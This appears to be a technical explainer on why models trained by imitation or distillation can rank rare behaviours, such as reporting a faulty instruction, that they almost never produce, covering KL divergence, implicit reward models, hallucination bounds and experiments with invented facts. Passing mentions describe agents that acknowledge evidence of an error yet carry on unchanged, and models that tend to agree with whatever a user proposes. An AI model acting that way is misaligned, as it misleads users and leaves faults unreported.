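# Why Learners Recognise Rare Behaviours They Never Produce: Imitation and Distillation

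## Producing a behaviour and recognising it

Imitation and distillation both train a machine-learning model by example. The model, or learner, receives the recorded outputs of a source, such as a human expert or a larger model, and training adjusts it until it gives similar outputs in similar situations. When a behaviour is rare, the learner can rate an example of it correctly when given one as input, yet almost never produce one.

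Suppose a large assistant model, the teacher, carries out office tasks. About once in a thousand tasks, it stops to report that its instruction is faulty, for example because the sheet it should total has two columns with the same name. A developer trains a smaller model, the student, on the teacher's work. Given a faulty task and two finished replies, the student scores the one that reports the fault above the one that carries on. When the student writes the reply itself, it carries on in every one of several thousand tasks.

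The case is invented, but measurements on real models show similar results. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, planted errors in 1,200 mathematics problems and gave each problem to 15 language models with and without an instruction to check the premises. OpenAI's o4-mini reported the error in 4.0% of the problems without the instruction and in 74.2% with it. GPT-4.1 reported it in 28.2% and 73.2%, respectively. Chen, Wu and Chang (2026), in *RPCBench*, gave eleven models, most of them newer, faulty requests for recommendations without hinting that anything was wrong. The models flagged 51.5% of the requests on average, and GPT-5.5 flagged 59.6%. The tasks in the two studies differ too much for the results to show a trend.

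An agent may acknowledge an error in writing and still not act on it. In 68 of the failed agent runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure showed. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 of these runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it but continued unchanged.

These studies show that a model's failure to mention a fault is poor evidence that it cannot detect the fault. They do not show that imitation caused the failure, because none of them compares a student with its teacher, and telling a model to check also changes its input.

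### Copying actions and copying probabilities

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe imitation learning as learning a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from an expert's recorded behaviour. The simplest form is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on situations paired with the actions the expert took in them. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one).

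At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_k p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

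Training on recorded text uses the cross-entropy loss. At each position the loss is $-\log p_S(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$, where $p_S$ is the student's probability for the recorded token. The loss is zero when this probability is one and grows as it falls.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis separate imitation from distillation by what the learner receives. At a crossroads, a driving model trained by imitation receives only the turn the expert took (a hard label), while a distilled one receives the teacher's probability for each possible turn (a soft label). Language-model researchers use "distillation" more loosely. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) also applies the term to training on text sampled from a teacher. This method, sequence distillation, in practice amounts to behaviour cloning with a model as the demonstrator. In logit distillation, the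 student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it token by token, so the student is also corrected on passages the teacher would never have written.

Suppose the teacher in the example gives reporting a probability of 0.001 on every task. A thousand sampled transcripts then contain one report on average, and there is a 37% chance that they contain none. If the student trains on soft labels instead, it receives the 0.001 probability in every transcript, at the point where a report could have begun.

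### Forward and reverse KL

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is not symmetric, so a developer has two versions to choose from. With $p_T$ for the teacher, $p_S$ for the student and $v$ running over all possible next tokens, they are:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)} \qquad\quad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_v p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

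Forward KL averages the log-ratio over the teacher's outputs, and reverse KL averages it over the student's. Training with cross-entropy minimises forward KL. As Song and Zheng write out, the cross-entropy against a teacher's soft labels equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, which does not depend on the student. Hard labels sampled from the teacher give the same cross-entropy on average, with added sampling noise.

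Now reduce the teacher's choice to two outcomes, reporting (0.001) and carrying on (0.999). The values below follow from the formulas with natural logarithms.

| Student's probability of reporting | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 0.0007 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0059 | 0.0010 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.0010 |

Forward KL keeps growing as the student makes the report less often, by about 0.0023 for each further factor of ten. Reverse KL levels off at 0.0010, its value when the student never makes the report. Both amounts are small compared with the divergence from everyday errors. If the teacher is evenly split between two common wordings and the student leans 60 to 40, either measure gives about 0.020, more than three times the forward KL of a student that makes the report a thousand times too seldom.

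Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, describe forward KL as mode-covering, because it penalises the student for assigning low probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher, and reverse KL as mode-seeking, because it penalises the student for assigning probability to outputs that are unlikely under the teacher. They also separate the direction of the KL from whether the teacher or the student generates the training text. Developers usually pair forward KL with text from the teacher and reverse KL with text from the student. When the teacher's full probabilities are available, either direction works with either kind of text, and Piskorz and colleagues trained students in all four combinations.

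### Rare choices and rare situations

"Once in a thousand tasks" is a production rate: the probability that a model shows a given behaviour when someone samples from it on a stated set of inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, supply the building block. They define the elicitation probability of a single query as the probability that a sampled output for that query shows the behaviour. The production rate is the average of this quantity over the inputs:

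$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\Pr(\text{the output for } x \text{ shows the behaviour})\big]$$

The same average production rate can come from a behaviour that is unlikely on every task or from one that is likely on a few tasks. One teacher might report with probability 0.001 on every task. Another might report almost always when an instruction is plainly faulty, which happens in one task out of a thousand, and otherwise never. Both have a production rate of about 0.001. Jones and colleagues' measure of behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, distinguishes the two. With a threshold of one half, it is zero for the first teacher and one in a thousand for the second.

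Much of the research on rare outputs concerns rare situations. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) covers models that always emit their single most probable token, so the input fully determines the output. Such a model never emits a less probable token, but it still responds to rare inputs, and its outputs can be rare only because the inputs that produce them are rare. The follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), starts from the observation that a model trained for low average loss can still produce very bad outputs on a small set of rare inputs.

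The training data needed also depends on why reporting is rare. If reporting is a rare choice, any task can be used for training, and soft labels give the right probability on all of them. If it belongs to a rare situation, ordinary tasks contain almost no information about it under hard or soft labels, so the developer has to find tasks with faulty instructions. A handful of those shows the behaviour clearly, even with hard labels.

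Real behaviour can mix the two. A teacher that meets a faulty instruction in one task out of 200, and reports a fifth of those faults, also produces a report in one task out of 1,000. Measured on faulty tasks alone, its rate is 20%, so a production rate means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on.

### Three kinds of recognition

Recognition here means that a model can tell a behaviour from its alternatives when given them as input. Researchers test for this in three ways, which can give conflicting results.

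In the likelihood test, the researcher runs a finished text through the model and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, so the model doesn't generate any new text. A student might give a certain report a probability of one in a million after a faulty instruction and one in a billion after a sound one. The student then ranks the two cases correctly, even though it writes practically no reports.

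A second method adds a trained part, usually a reward head. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and reply into one number. Training on pairs of better and worse replies teaches it to give the better reply the higher number. A discriminator, which is closely related, is a classifier trained to tell the demonstrator's outputs from the learner's. Success shows that the representation contains the information needed to tell outputs apart, but such scores need some caution as evidence because the ability to use that information comes partly from the training labels.

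The third way is to ask the model about the reply. The prompt contains the reply and a question such as "Is this a good response?", and the score is the probability that the model assigns to the token "Yes".

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows that the probability a model assigns to a statement can conflict with its answer when asked whether the statement is true. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, "fruit" is the most probable continuation of "Olives are a kind of", yet the model answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. The reverse happens with poodles: the model affirms that they are mammals but gives "mammal" a comparatively low score as a continuation. Across a set of such category questions, the scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.76. The correlation fell to 0.55 among the correct pairs alone, so part of the overall agreement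 came from both methods separating true from false.

Research on grammar and word prediction has studied this disagreement for longer. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compared direct probability measurements with three ways of asking the model for a judgement. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) attributed part of the difference to the extra demands of answering a question, which can hide abilities that a small model's probabilities reveal. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song and Mahowald (2025) tested 21 open models and concluded that prompted answers should not replace string probabilities as a measure of linguistic knowledge.

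Trained scores can differ from both likelihood-based scores and a model's own statements. Razin and colleagues trained reward heads and likelihood-based scores from the same models on the same data. The likelihood-based scores depended more on a reply's exact wording and did worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the replies, but they held up as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), researchers silently corrupted earlier steps in chains of arithmetic. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, detected errors that the model's stated confidence did not reflect. A claim that the student recognises the report is therefore incomplete without the method used to measure recognition.

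### The generation-verification gap, and what "never" means

The generation-verification gap is the amount by which a model's accuracy in checking answers exceeds its accuracy in producing them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three classes of gap: factual (recognising the name of a capital but not recalling it), computational (checking a solution that is hard to find) and aesthetic (preferring better prose than one can write). In an extreme computational case, Razin and colleagues trained a small model, Pythia-1B, to rank routes through a graph, where a valid route visits every point once and returns to the start. The model's likelihood-based score ranked the valid route above the invalid one in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model generated no valid routes.

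Comparing raw accuracy at producing answers with raw accuracy at checking them makes models look better at checking than they are. A coin toss gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, whereas random text almost never names the capital of France. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score a constant answer would get. If one candidate in ten is wrong, a model that always says "correct" scores 90%, so only accuracy above 90% counts. The choice of wrong candidates also matters, since "Banana" is easier to reject than "London".

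The faulty-instruction case fits none of the three classes neatly. The student may be able to write the sentence that reports a fault but not write it often enough. The generation-verification gap also compares two abilities of one model, whereas a student has lost a behaviour if it produces it less often than its teacher does. If a teacher reports only one fault in a thousand, a perfect copy of it would show a wide gap even though it had lost nothing.

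Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the decoding settings cut off unlikely tokens, the student has some chance of writing a report. "Never produces" always means "not in *n* samples under these decoding settings". When the true probability is well below 1/*n*, the observed rate is nearly always zero and, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* points out, can't be used to distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from one ten billion times smaller. If the student in the example reported in one task in ten thousand on average, 90% of thousand-task tests would still contain no reports. If it reported in one task in a million, almost any test of practical size would contain none, but the chance of at least one report over a million tasks would be 63%.

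## How a model can rank what it almost never produces

Suppose the student in the office example meets a faulty task, and a researcher shows it two possible reports of the fault. One names the duplicated column correctly, and the student gives it a probability of $10^{-9}$. The other names the wrong column and gets $10^{-12}$. To rank them, the researcher needs only the ratio of the two probabilities:

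$$\ln\frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-12}} = \ln 1000 \approx 6.9 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of log-probability under natural logarithms, and a difference of 6.9 nats corresponds to a factor of 1,000 in probability. The correct report therefore ranks higher by a wide margin. But the student writes it with a probability of only $10^{-9}$, so the developer would have to sample about a billion replies, on average, to see it once.

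Training could multiply or divide both probabilities by a million without changing the ranking. If it multiplied them, the correct report would appear about once in 1,000 replies. If it divided them, no test of practical size would contain either report. Because the ranking doesn't show how often either reply appears, it is worth also recording the log-probabilities, from which those frequencies can be calculated.

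The researcher also makes the model's task much easier by supplying the candidates. Choosing the better of two given replies takes one bit of information, while picking out one reply with a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 30 bits, or roughly 30 yes-or-no choices that must all be right.

### Single texts and whole behaviours

This arithmetic explains how a student can rank one rare reply above another, but it doesn't yet explain how a student that nearly always carries on can score a report above a reply that carries on. If each behaviour had only one possible wording and the student reported once in a million tasks, it would assign the reply that carries on about a million times the likelihood of the report.

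However, a behaviour can usually be worded in many ways. A ranking compares individual texts, while a production rate adds up the probabilities of all the texts that show the behaviour. Suppose the student writes a report once in a million tasks, always in the same words, and otherwise carries on, with its replies spread evenly over a billion different wordings. The report then has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and each carrying-on reply has about $10^{-9}$, so the report ranks above every one of them. This ranking is correct, but only because carrying on has so many more wordings, and it would be the same on a sound task.

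A researcher can avoid this problem by comparing the student's probability for the same report after faulty and sound instructions, or by comparing the student's probabilities with another model's. Razin and colleagues' theorem, discussed below, concerns the comparison with another model.

### Many steps against one decision

Long answers have low probabilities because the probabilities of their tokens multiply. If a model gives each of twenty tokens in an answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of $0.5^{20}$, or about $10^{-6}$. When a researcher shows the model that answer and asks whether it is correct, the model has to get only one token right, "Yes" or "No". Davidson and colleagues suggest that this difference plausibly widens the gap between recognising facts and producing them, because checking means choosing among very few tokens, while writing an answer means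 sampling a sequence from the full vocabulary, which gets harder with each step.

Multiplying token probabilities makes a long answer rare, but it can also make the answer easier to rank. Suppose each token of a twenty-token right answer has probability 0.5, and each token of a wrong answer of the same length has probability 0.4. The wrong answer's total probability is about $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$, so the right answer is 87 times as likely, compared with only 1.25 times at a single token. Over forty tokens the ratio would grow to about 7,500, while the right answer's probability would fall to about $10^{-12}$.

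Two things limit this argument. The figure of $10^{-6}$ is the probability of one exact text. If a thousand wordings of the answer were each that likely, the model would produce one of them about once in a thousand attempts. The argument also assumes uncertainty at every token. If a student seldom begins a report but reliably finishes once it has begun, its production rate is close to the probability of beginning, however long the report is. Compounding matters most for answers in which every step is another chance to go wrong, such as a proof or a route through a graph.

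### Scoring a reply against a reference model

To compare a reply's probability under two models, Razin and colleagues use the score

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model (usually the same model before training) and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the scale. A language model used this way is an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model computes its score with a separate reward head.

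The score measures how much more probable training has made a reply. If the probability of a report rises from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-9}$, the report scores $6.9\beta$. A reply that carries on without reporting scores zero if its probability stays at one in ten. The report ranks higher even though the model is still a hundred million times more likely to carry on.

For each training pair of a better reply $y^+$ and a worse reply $y^-$, the loss for both kinds of reward model is

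$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between zero and one. Only the difference between the scores enters this loss, so it can fall while both replies remain improbable. It can even fall while the better reply loses probability, as long as the worse reply loses more. Razin and colleagues refer to earlier work on preference training in which the better reply's score did fall.

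### Razin and colleagues' theorem

Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model doesn't have to learn to produce correct answers in order to recognise them. Other researchers had suggested that implicit models rank less accurately than explicit ones because raising a reply's score also means raising its probability, which would make recognising correct answers depend on learning to produce them.

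They take a task in which every prompt $x$ has a set $C(x)$ of correct replies. A scoring function is a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct reply at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, on every prompt. Their Theorem 1 is that the implicit reward of $\pi$ can be a verifier with margin $\delta$ even if, for every prompt,

$$\pi(C(x) \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x) \mid x) \cdot e^{\delta/\beta}$$

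The left side is the trained model's total probability of giving a correct reply. The model can therefore rank perfectly even though this probability has grown by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

The proof constructs such a model from the reference model. It multiplies the probability of every correct reply by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and leaves the incorrect replies unchanged. The probabilities now sum to more than one, so it divides them all by their new total, $Z(x)$. Every correct reply then scores $\delta - \beta \ln Z(x)$ and every incorrect reply scores $-\beta \ln Z(x)$, a difference of exactly $\delta$, as the definition requires. Since $Z(x)$ is greater than one, the division only lowers probabilities, so no correct reply ends up more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference model.

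With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The table applies the construction to four reference models.

| Reference model's probability of a correct reply | Probability after the construction | Average samples per correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-12}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 45 million |
| $10^{-9}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 45,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.022 | 46 |
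| $10^{-4}$ | 0.69 | 1.5 |

All four resulting models rank every pair correctly by the same margin. Yet one gives a correct reply in most attempts, and another would almost never give one. This difference comes entirely from their starting points.

The factor of 22,000 is arbitrary, because it depends only on the ratio $\delta/\beta$, and any positive margin gives a perfect ranking. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, correct replies become at most 1% more likely, and the model still ranks every pair correctly. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is about $10^{43}$, so the inequality sets no useful limit, since a probability can't exceed one.

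A corollary extends the result to tasks that get harder as the prompt gets longer. Razin and colleagues call a model an efficient generator if its probability of a correct reply shrinks no faster than polynomially with the prompt's length, so that the number of samples needed stays manageable. If the reference model is not an efficient generator, the verifier built from it may not be one either. For example, if the reference model's chance of success halves with every point added to a graph, a factor of 22,000 makes up for about 14 extra points, and beyond that correct replies become as scarce as before.

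Theorem 1 proves that a model's probabilities can rank answers even if the model isn't good at producing them. This is an existence result, and its construction starts from the full set of correct replies, which a developer training a real model doesn't have. It doesn't follow that gradient training will find such a model, or that a network of a given size could compute its probabilities token by token. The theorem also doesn't rule out verifiers that often produce correct replies.

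### The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment

To test whether ordinary training can produce the same result, Razin and colleagues used the route-ranking task mentioned earlier. Each prompt lists ten points and the edges between some of them. A correct reply orders the points into a valid route, known as a Hamiltonian cycle. They generated 1,000 graphs for training and 200 for testing, each with one valid and one invalid ordering. They trained Pythia-1B as an implicit reward model and, separately, as an explicit one.

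| | Implicit reward model | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy, training graphs | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking accuracy, test graphs | 0.993 | 0.980 |
| Valid cycles generated | 0 | does not generate |

The accuracies are averages over three training runs. To test generation, the researchers sampled one ordering for each training and test graph without adjusting the model's probabilities, and none was a valid cycle. The pattern held when they changed the learning rate, $\beta$, graph size and edge density.

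That is strong evidence that a model can learn to rank without learning to generate at a useful rate. The exact rate is less certain, because a result of zero in a run of 1,200 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.25%. A cycle through ten points can begin at any of them and run in either direction, so a graph with only one cycle has 20 valid orderings out of 3.6 million. On such a graph, a model that produced valid orderings a hundred times as often as random guessing would still produce none in about half of runs of 1,200 samples.

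The ranking test was also less demanding than the theorem's definition of a verifier, which covers every pair of correct and incorrect replies. The graphs had on average about 17 of the 45 possible edges. A random ordering would use about six missing edges, making it much easier to reject than an ordering with a single mistake. The model's 99.3% accuracy on one pair per graph therefore doesn't show that it could reject its own near misses, which it would have to do if a developer used it to pick the best of many samples.

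A Hamiltonian cycle is easy to check but hard to find unless P = NP, the unproven and widely doubted proposition that every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. That hardness concerns how the work grows with the size of the graph. Ten points have only 181,440 different circular routes, which an ordinary computer can search almost instantly. Pythia-1B's failure on graphs this small is therefore better explained by its training, in which the loss depended only on the difference between two supplied orderings, than by the hardness of the problem.

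### Where likelihood rankings fail

The Hamiltonian-cycle test used the same vertex labels as training, but likelihood-based scores can fail badly when the wording changes. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues gave models statements to agree or disagree with and trained them to score replies such as "In my view, the answer is yes" above replies such as "My judgement: no". Implicit and explicit reward models both reached an accuracy of 1 on these wordings. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 0.02.

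Random guessing would have given 0.5, so the implicit models were ranking the paraphrases almost exactly backwards. Razin and colleagues traced this to the way training changes token probabilities. The probabilities of all tokens at a given position sum to one, so when training makes "yes" more likely, it can make "certainly" less likely and lower the score of a reply with the same meaning. An explicit model's reward head scores the internal representation of the whole reply, which tends to be similar for replies with similar meanings.

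The researchers also proved that this failure occurs in a simpler setting. They assumed that every reply is one token long and that training changes only the output weights, which turn the internal representation into token scores. Training on preference pairs then does not change the weights of any token outside those pairs. Two such tokens keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, so the implicit model gives them equal scores and its accuracy on them stays at 0.5.

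On more realistic data, accuracy fell less but still substantially. After training on 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions, implicit models ranked 97% of held-out pairs correctly. On another set of mathematics pairs, with solutions in a different form, they ranked 52% correctly, compared with 99% for explicit models. But when models were trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code, implicit models scored 72% and explicit ones 62%. Likelihood-based recognition is therefore sometimes the more accurate method, but its accuracy on one set of wordings is poor evidence of its accuracy on another.

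In the office example, a high score for one report of a fault may therefore reflect how that report is phrased. A researcher should test several wordings and include tasks with no fault, where the same reports would be wrong. All of these experiments used models trained on preference pairs. The formula for the score can also be applied to a student and the model it started from, but the experiments don't show how accurate the score would be after imitation.

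### Why poor recognition implies poor generation

The arguments so far separate recognition from production, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connects them in one direction. It proves that, under certain conditions, a model whose probabilities can't separate valid statements from false ones will also generate false ones.

They divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid texts and a set $E$ of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. They then use the language model as a classifier. Half of the test examples are valid texts drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from $E$. The classifier labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The share of test examples it labels wrongly is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$,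 with "iiv" short for "Is-It-Valid". The probability that a text sampled from the model is an error, written $\text{err}$, then satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - m$$

The term $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For a model that answers prompts, it becomes the largest number of valid replies to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong replies to any prompt. The term $m$ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's own samples have a probability above the threshold and how often texts from the training distribution do. Kalai and colleagues write this term as $\delta$, which here already stands for the margin.

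The proof deals separately with the classifier's two types of mistake. Each error that it wrongly accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test distribution, but the model generates that error with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. The classifier wrongly rejects a valid text when the model gives that text a probability below the threshold. If the model is well calibrated, its own samples fall below the threshold about as often as training texts do. Valid texts below the threshold make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

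For example, a question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the first correction is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of the test and $m$ is 0.01, the model's answers must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model can only guess at dates missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues use the number of facts that appear exactly once in that text to estimate how many are missing. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, they expect a base model (one that has only been pretrained) to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The earlier paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) established a similar bound for a simpler setting without prompts or "I don't know" answers.

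### How a model can escape the bound

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors. Its likelihoods are useless for picking out correct dates, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is high, but $m$ is high too. Suppose the training text gives a date in 90% of cases and "I don't know" in the rest. The classifier then rejects every correct date, so $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.9. The model's samples are always above the threshold, but training texts are above it only 10% of the time, so $m$ is also 0.9. The two terms cancel, and the bound allows an error rate of zero. The same is true of a model that only repeats memorised training texts.

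Training with cross-entropy works against such escapes. Kalai and colleagues show that $m$ equals the slope of the loss when one scales all the probabilities above the threshold up or down. If $m$ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make it should end training with a small $m$. Later training by other methods, such as reinforcement learning, can make a model less calibrated, so the bound applies most directly to base models.

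Kalai and colleagues also mention distillation as a case in which the training examples are prompts paired with valid replies. Even if a teacher's transcripts contained no mistakes, a calibrated student trained on them would still generate errors wherever its probabilities couldn't separate correct replies from incorrect ones. In a later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again trace false statements to statistical pressure from next-word training and to evaluations that reward guessing.

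### Why the implication does not run backwards

The inequality can be rearranged to give

$$\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{err} + \frac{|V|}{|E|} + m\right)$$

If a calibrated model rarely generates errors, and there are far more possible errors than valid texts, its likelihoods must also classify texts well as valid or erroneous. But a low classification error only makes the lower bound on the generation error rate, $\text{err}$, small, and the actual rate can be much higher.

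Suppose the training texts always give the right date for one person's birthday, but a model gives that date a probability of 0.01, one particular wrong date 0.99, and the remaining 363 dates zero. The threshold is 1/364, or about 0.0027, so the classifier accepts the right date and rejects every wrong date except the one with 0.99. Because the test draws errors uniformly, that date makes up only 1/728 of it, and the classifier is more than 99.8% accurate. $m$ is zero because the model's samples and the training texts are all above the threshold, yet the model gives the wrong date 99% of the time.

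The example is extreme, and cross-entropy training would penalise such a model heavily. But it shows how much a recognition score can depend on the choice of wrong answers. If the test had paired the right date only with the wrong date that the model usually gives, the model would have assigned the wrong date the higher likelihood.

Kalai and colleagues' bound is also limited for rare behaviours because it covers errors, not omissions. Suppose the teacher reports a fault in one task out of a thousand and carries on in the others, and both kinds of reply count as valid. A student that never reports a fault then makes no errors in this sense. If carrying on with a faulty task counts as an error instead, the teacher's own transcripts contain errors, which breaks the assumption that the training text has none. The bound does not show in either case that the student has lost a behaviour.

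### Which arguments apply to which gap

Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps by what the model checks, how objectively researchers can score it, and how easily they can trace the ability to particular training data. The difference between ratios and absolute probabilities applies to all three gaps because it holds for any two texts. The other arguments apply to only some of the gaps.

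In the factual class, answers are right or wrong, and researchers can trace them to specific training sentences. Razin and colleagues' theorem applies because each question has a definite set of correct answers. Kalai and colleagues' bound applies most directly here, especially to facts that follow no pattern, but it explains why recognition and production fail together, not why one succeeds without the other. Compounding explains little when the answer is as short as "Paris". More likely, recognition is easier in that case because the question "Is Paris the capital of France?" already contains the name the model would otherwise have to recall. Davidson and colleagues compare this with cognitive psychology's distinction between recognising a name on a list and remembering it unaided. Whether models learn to recognise a fact before they can produce it is an experimental question.

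Computational answers are also right or wrong, but the ability to find them probably draws on many scattered training examples. Compounding matters most in this class, and the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is direct evidence of such a gap. Kalai and colleagues also apply their bound to intractable questions, such as asking a model to decrypt a message, but their classifier uses only the probability the model gives to an answer. A model that worked through a proposed answer step by step might check it correctly even when its likelihoods don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

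Aesthetic judgements fit the theory least well. Razin and colleagues' theorem and Kalai and colleagues' bound require each reply to be either acceptable or unacceptable, but the quality of prose is a matter of degree. The closest evidence comes from Razin and colleagues' tests on general chat, in which models ranked pairs of replies by quality. Implicit reward models agreed with the preference labels on 65% of held-out pairs, and explicit reward models on 75%. The models could therefore recognise better replies to some extent, but the researchers didn't measure whether they could also write them.

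Razin and colleagues' theorem, unlike Kalai and colleagues' bound, covers the student that almost never reports a faulty instruction, if the correct replies to a faulty task are all the adequate reports and nothing else. The student could then rank every such report above every reply that carries on with the task, while its chance of writing a report stayed close to that of the model it started from.

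## When recognition is learned before production, and when it is not

A model's probabilities can in theory rank answers that it almost never writes, but this doesn't show whether recognition or production develops first in ordinary training. Davidson and colleagues tested this by teaching language models facts that the researchers had invented, so the models couldn't have seen them before.

### Teaching models invented facts

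The facts covered politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias, with 25 in each category. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. With ten paraphrases per fact, there were 1,500 training sentences. The researchers fine-tuned a small model (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a large one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four open families: Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2.

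The models trained only on the paraphrased sentences. After each pass through them (an epoch), the researchers tested production by asking for the cure, and recognition by asking whether a given answer was right. Accepting true answers and rejecting false ones counted equally towards the recognition score, so guessing scored 50%. Models tend to agree with whatever a user proposes, so each recognition question came in two forms, one asking whether the answer was correct and the other whether it was incorrect.

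In all eight models, recognition improved before production. For a while, each model judged answers well above chance but produced almost none of them. Production then caught up, sooner in the larger models, though the smallest Phi-4 model still had a gap when training ended.

The false answers in this test were fairly easy to reject. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers made them by pairing an invented answer with a real entity, for example by asking whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model could score perfectly without knowing which cure belongs to which disease, by accepting any pair of invented names and rejecting any pair that mixed an invented name with a real one. If the test had swapped cures between invented diseases, recognition's lead over production might have been smaller.

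### Why the loss curve does not show the gap

A developer can't find the gap between recognition and production by watching the training loss, which can fall steadily while the gap opens, peaks and closes. The loss depends on the probabilities of single tokens, but the probability of writing a whole answer is the product of those probabilities, so it can rise suddenly while the loss falls steadily.

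Suppose an invented name has five tokens and the model gives each correct token the same probability. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions, not taken from the experiment.

| Probability of each token | Loss per token | Probability of writing the whole name |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.00001 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.59 |

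Halfway down the table, the loss has already fallen by 70%, but the model still writes the name only 3% of the time. To recognise the name, the model only has to assign it a higher probability than a wrong one, which may happen much earlier. The loss also averages over every token in the sentence, including ordinary words such as "can be cured by", which makes it even harder to judge from the loss how well the model has learned the name.

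### Forgetting and updating

Davidson and colleagues next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Production of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. Recognition settled higher still in larger models and in models that had trained on the invented facts for longer. The loss on the original sentences rose as production collapsed, but it kept rising after recognition levelled off.

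If behaviours follow the same pattern as facts, a student could learn to report faulty instructions, lose the habit during later training on other material, and still recognise a good report. The experiment didn't test this. It is a plausible explanation for why a student recognises good reports but seldom produces them, but the student may also have lacked examples to learn from.

In the last phase, the researchers rewrote every training sentence to give a new answer and continued training. The models then produced the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked, they accepted both as correct. Davidson and colleagues call this a multi-verse state and point out that none of the training sentences marked the old answer as no longer correct. A model can therefore accept an answer because it appeared in training, whether or not it is still right.

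### Share prices, game scores and lottery numbers

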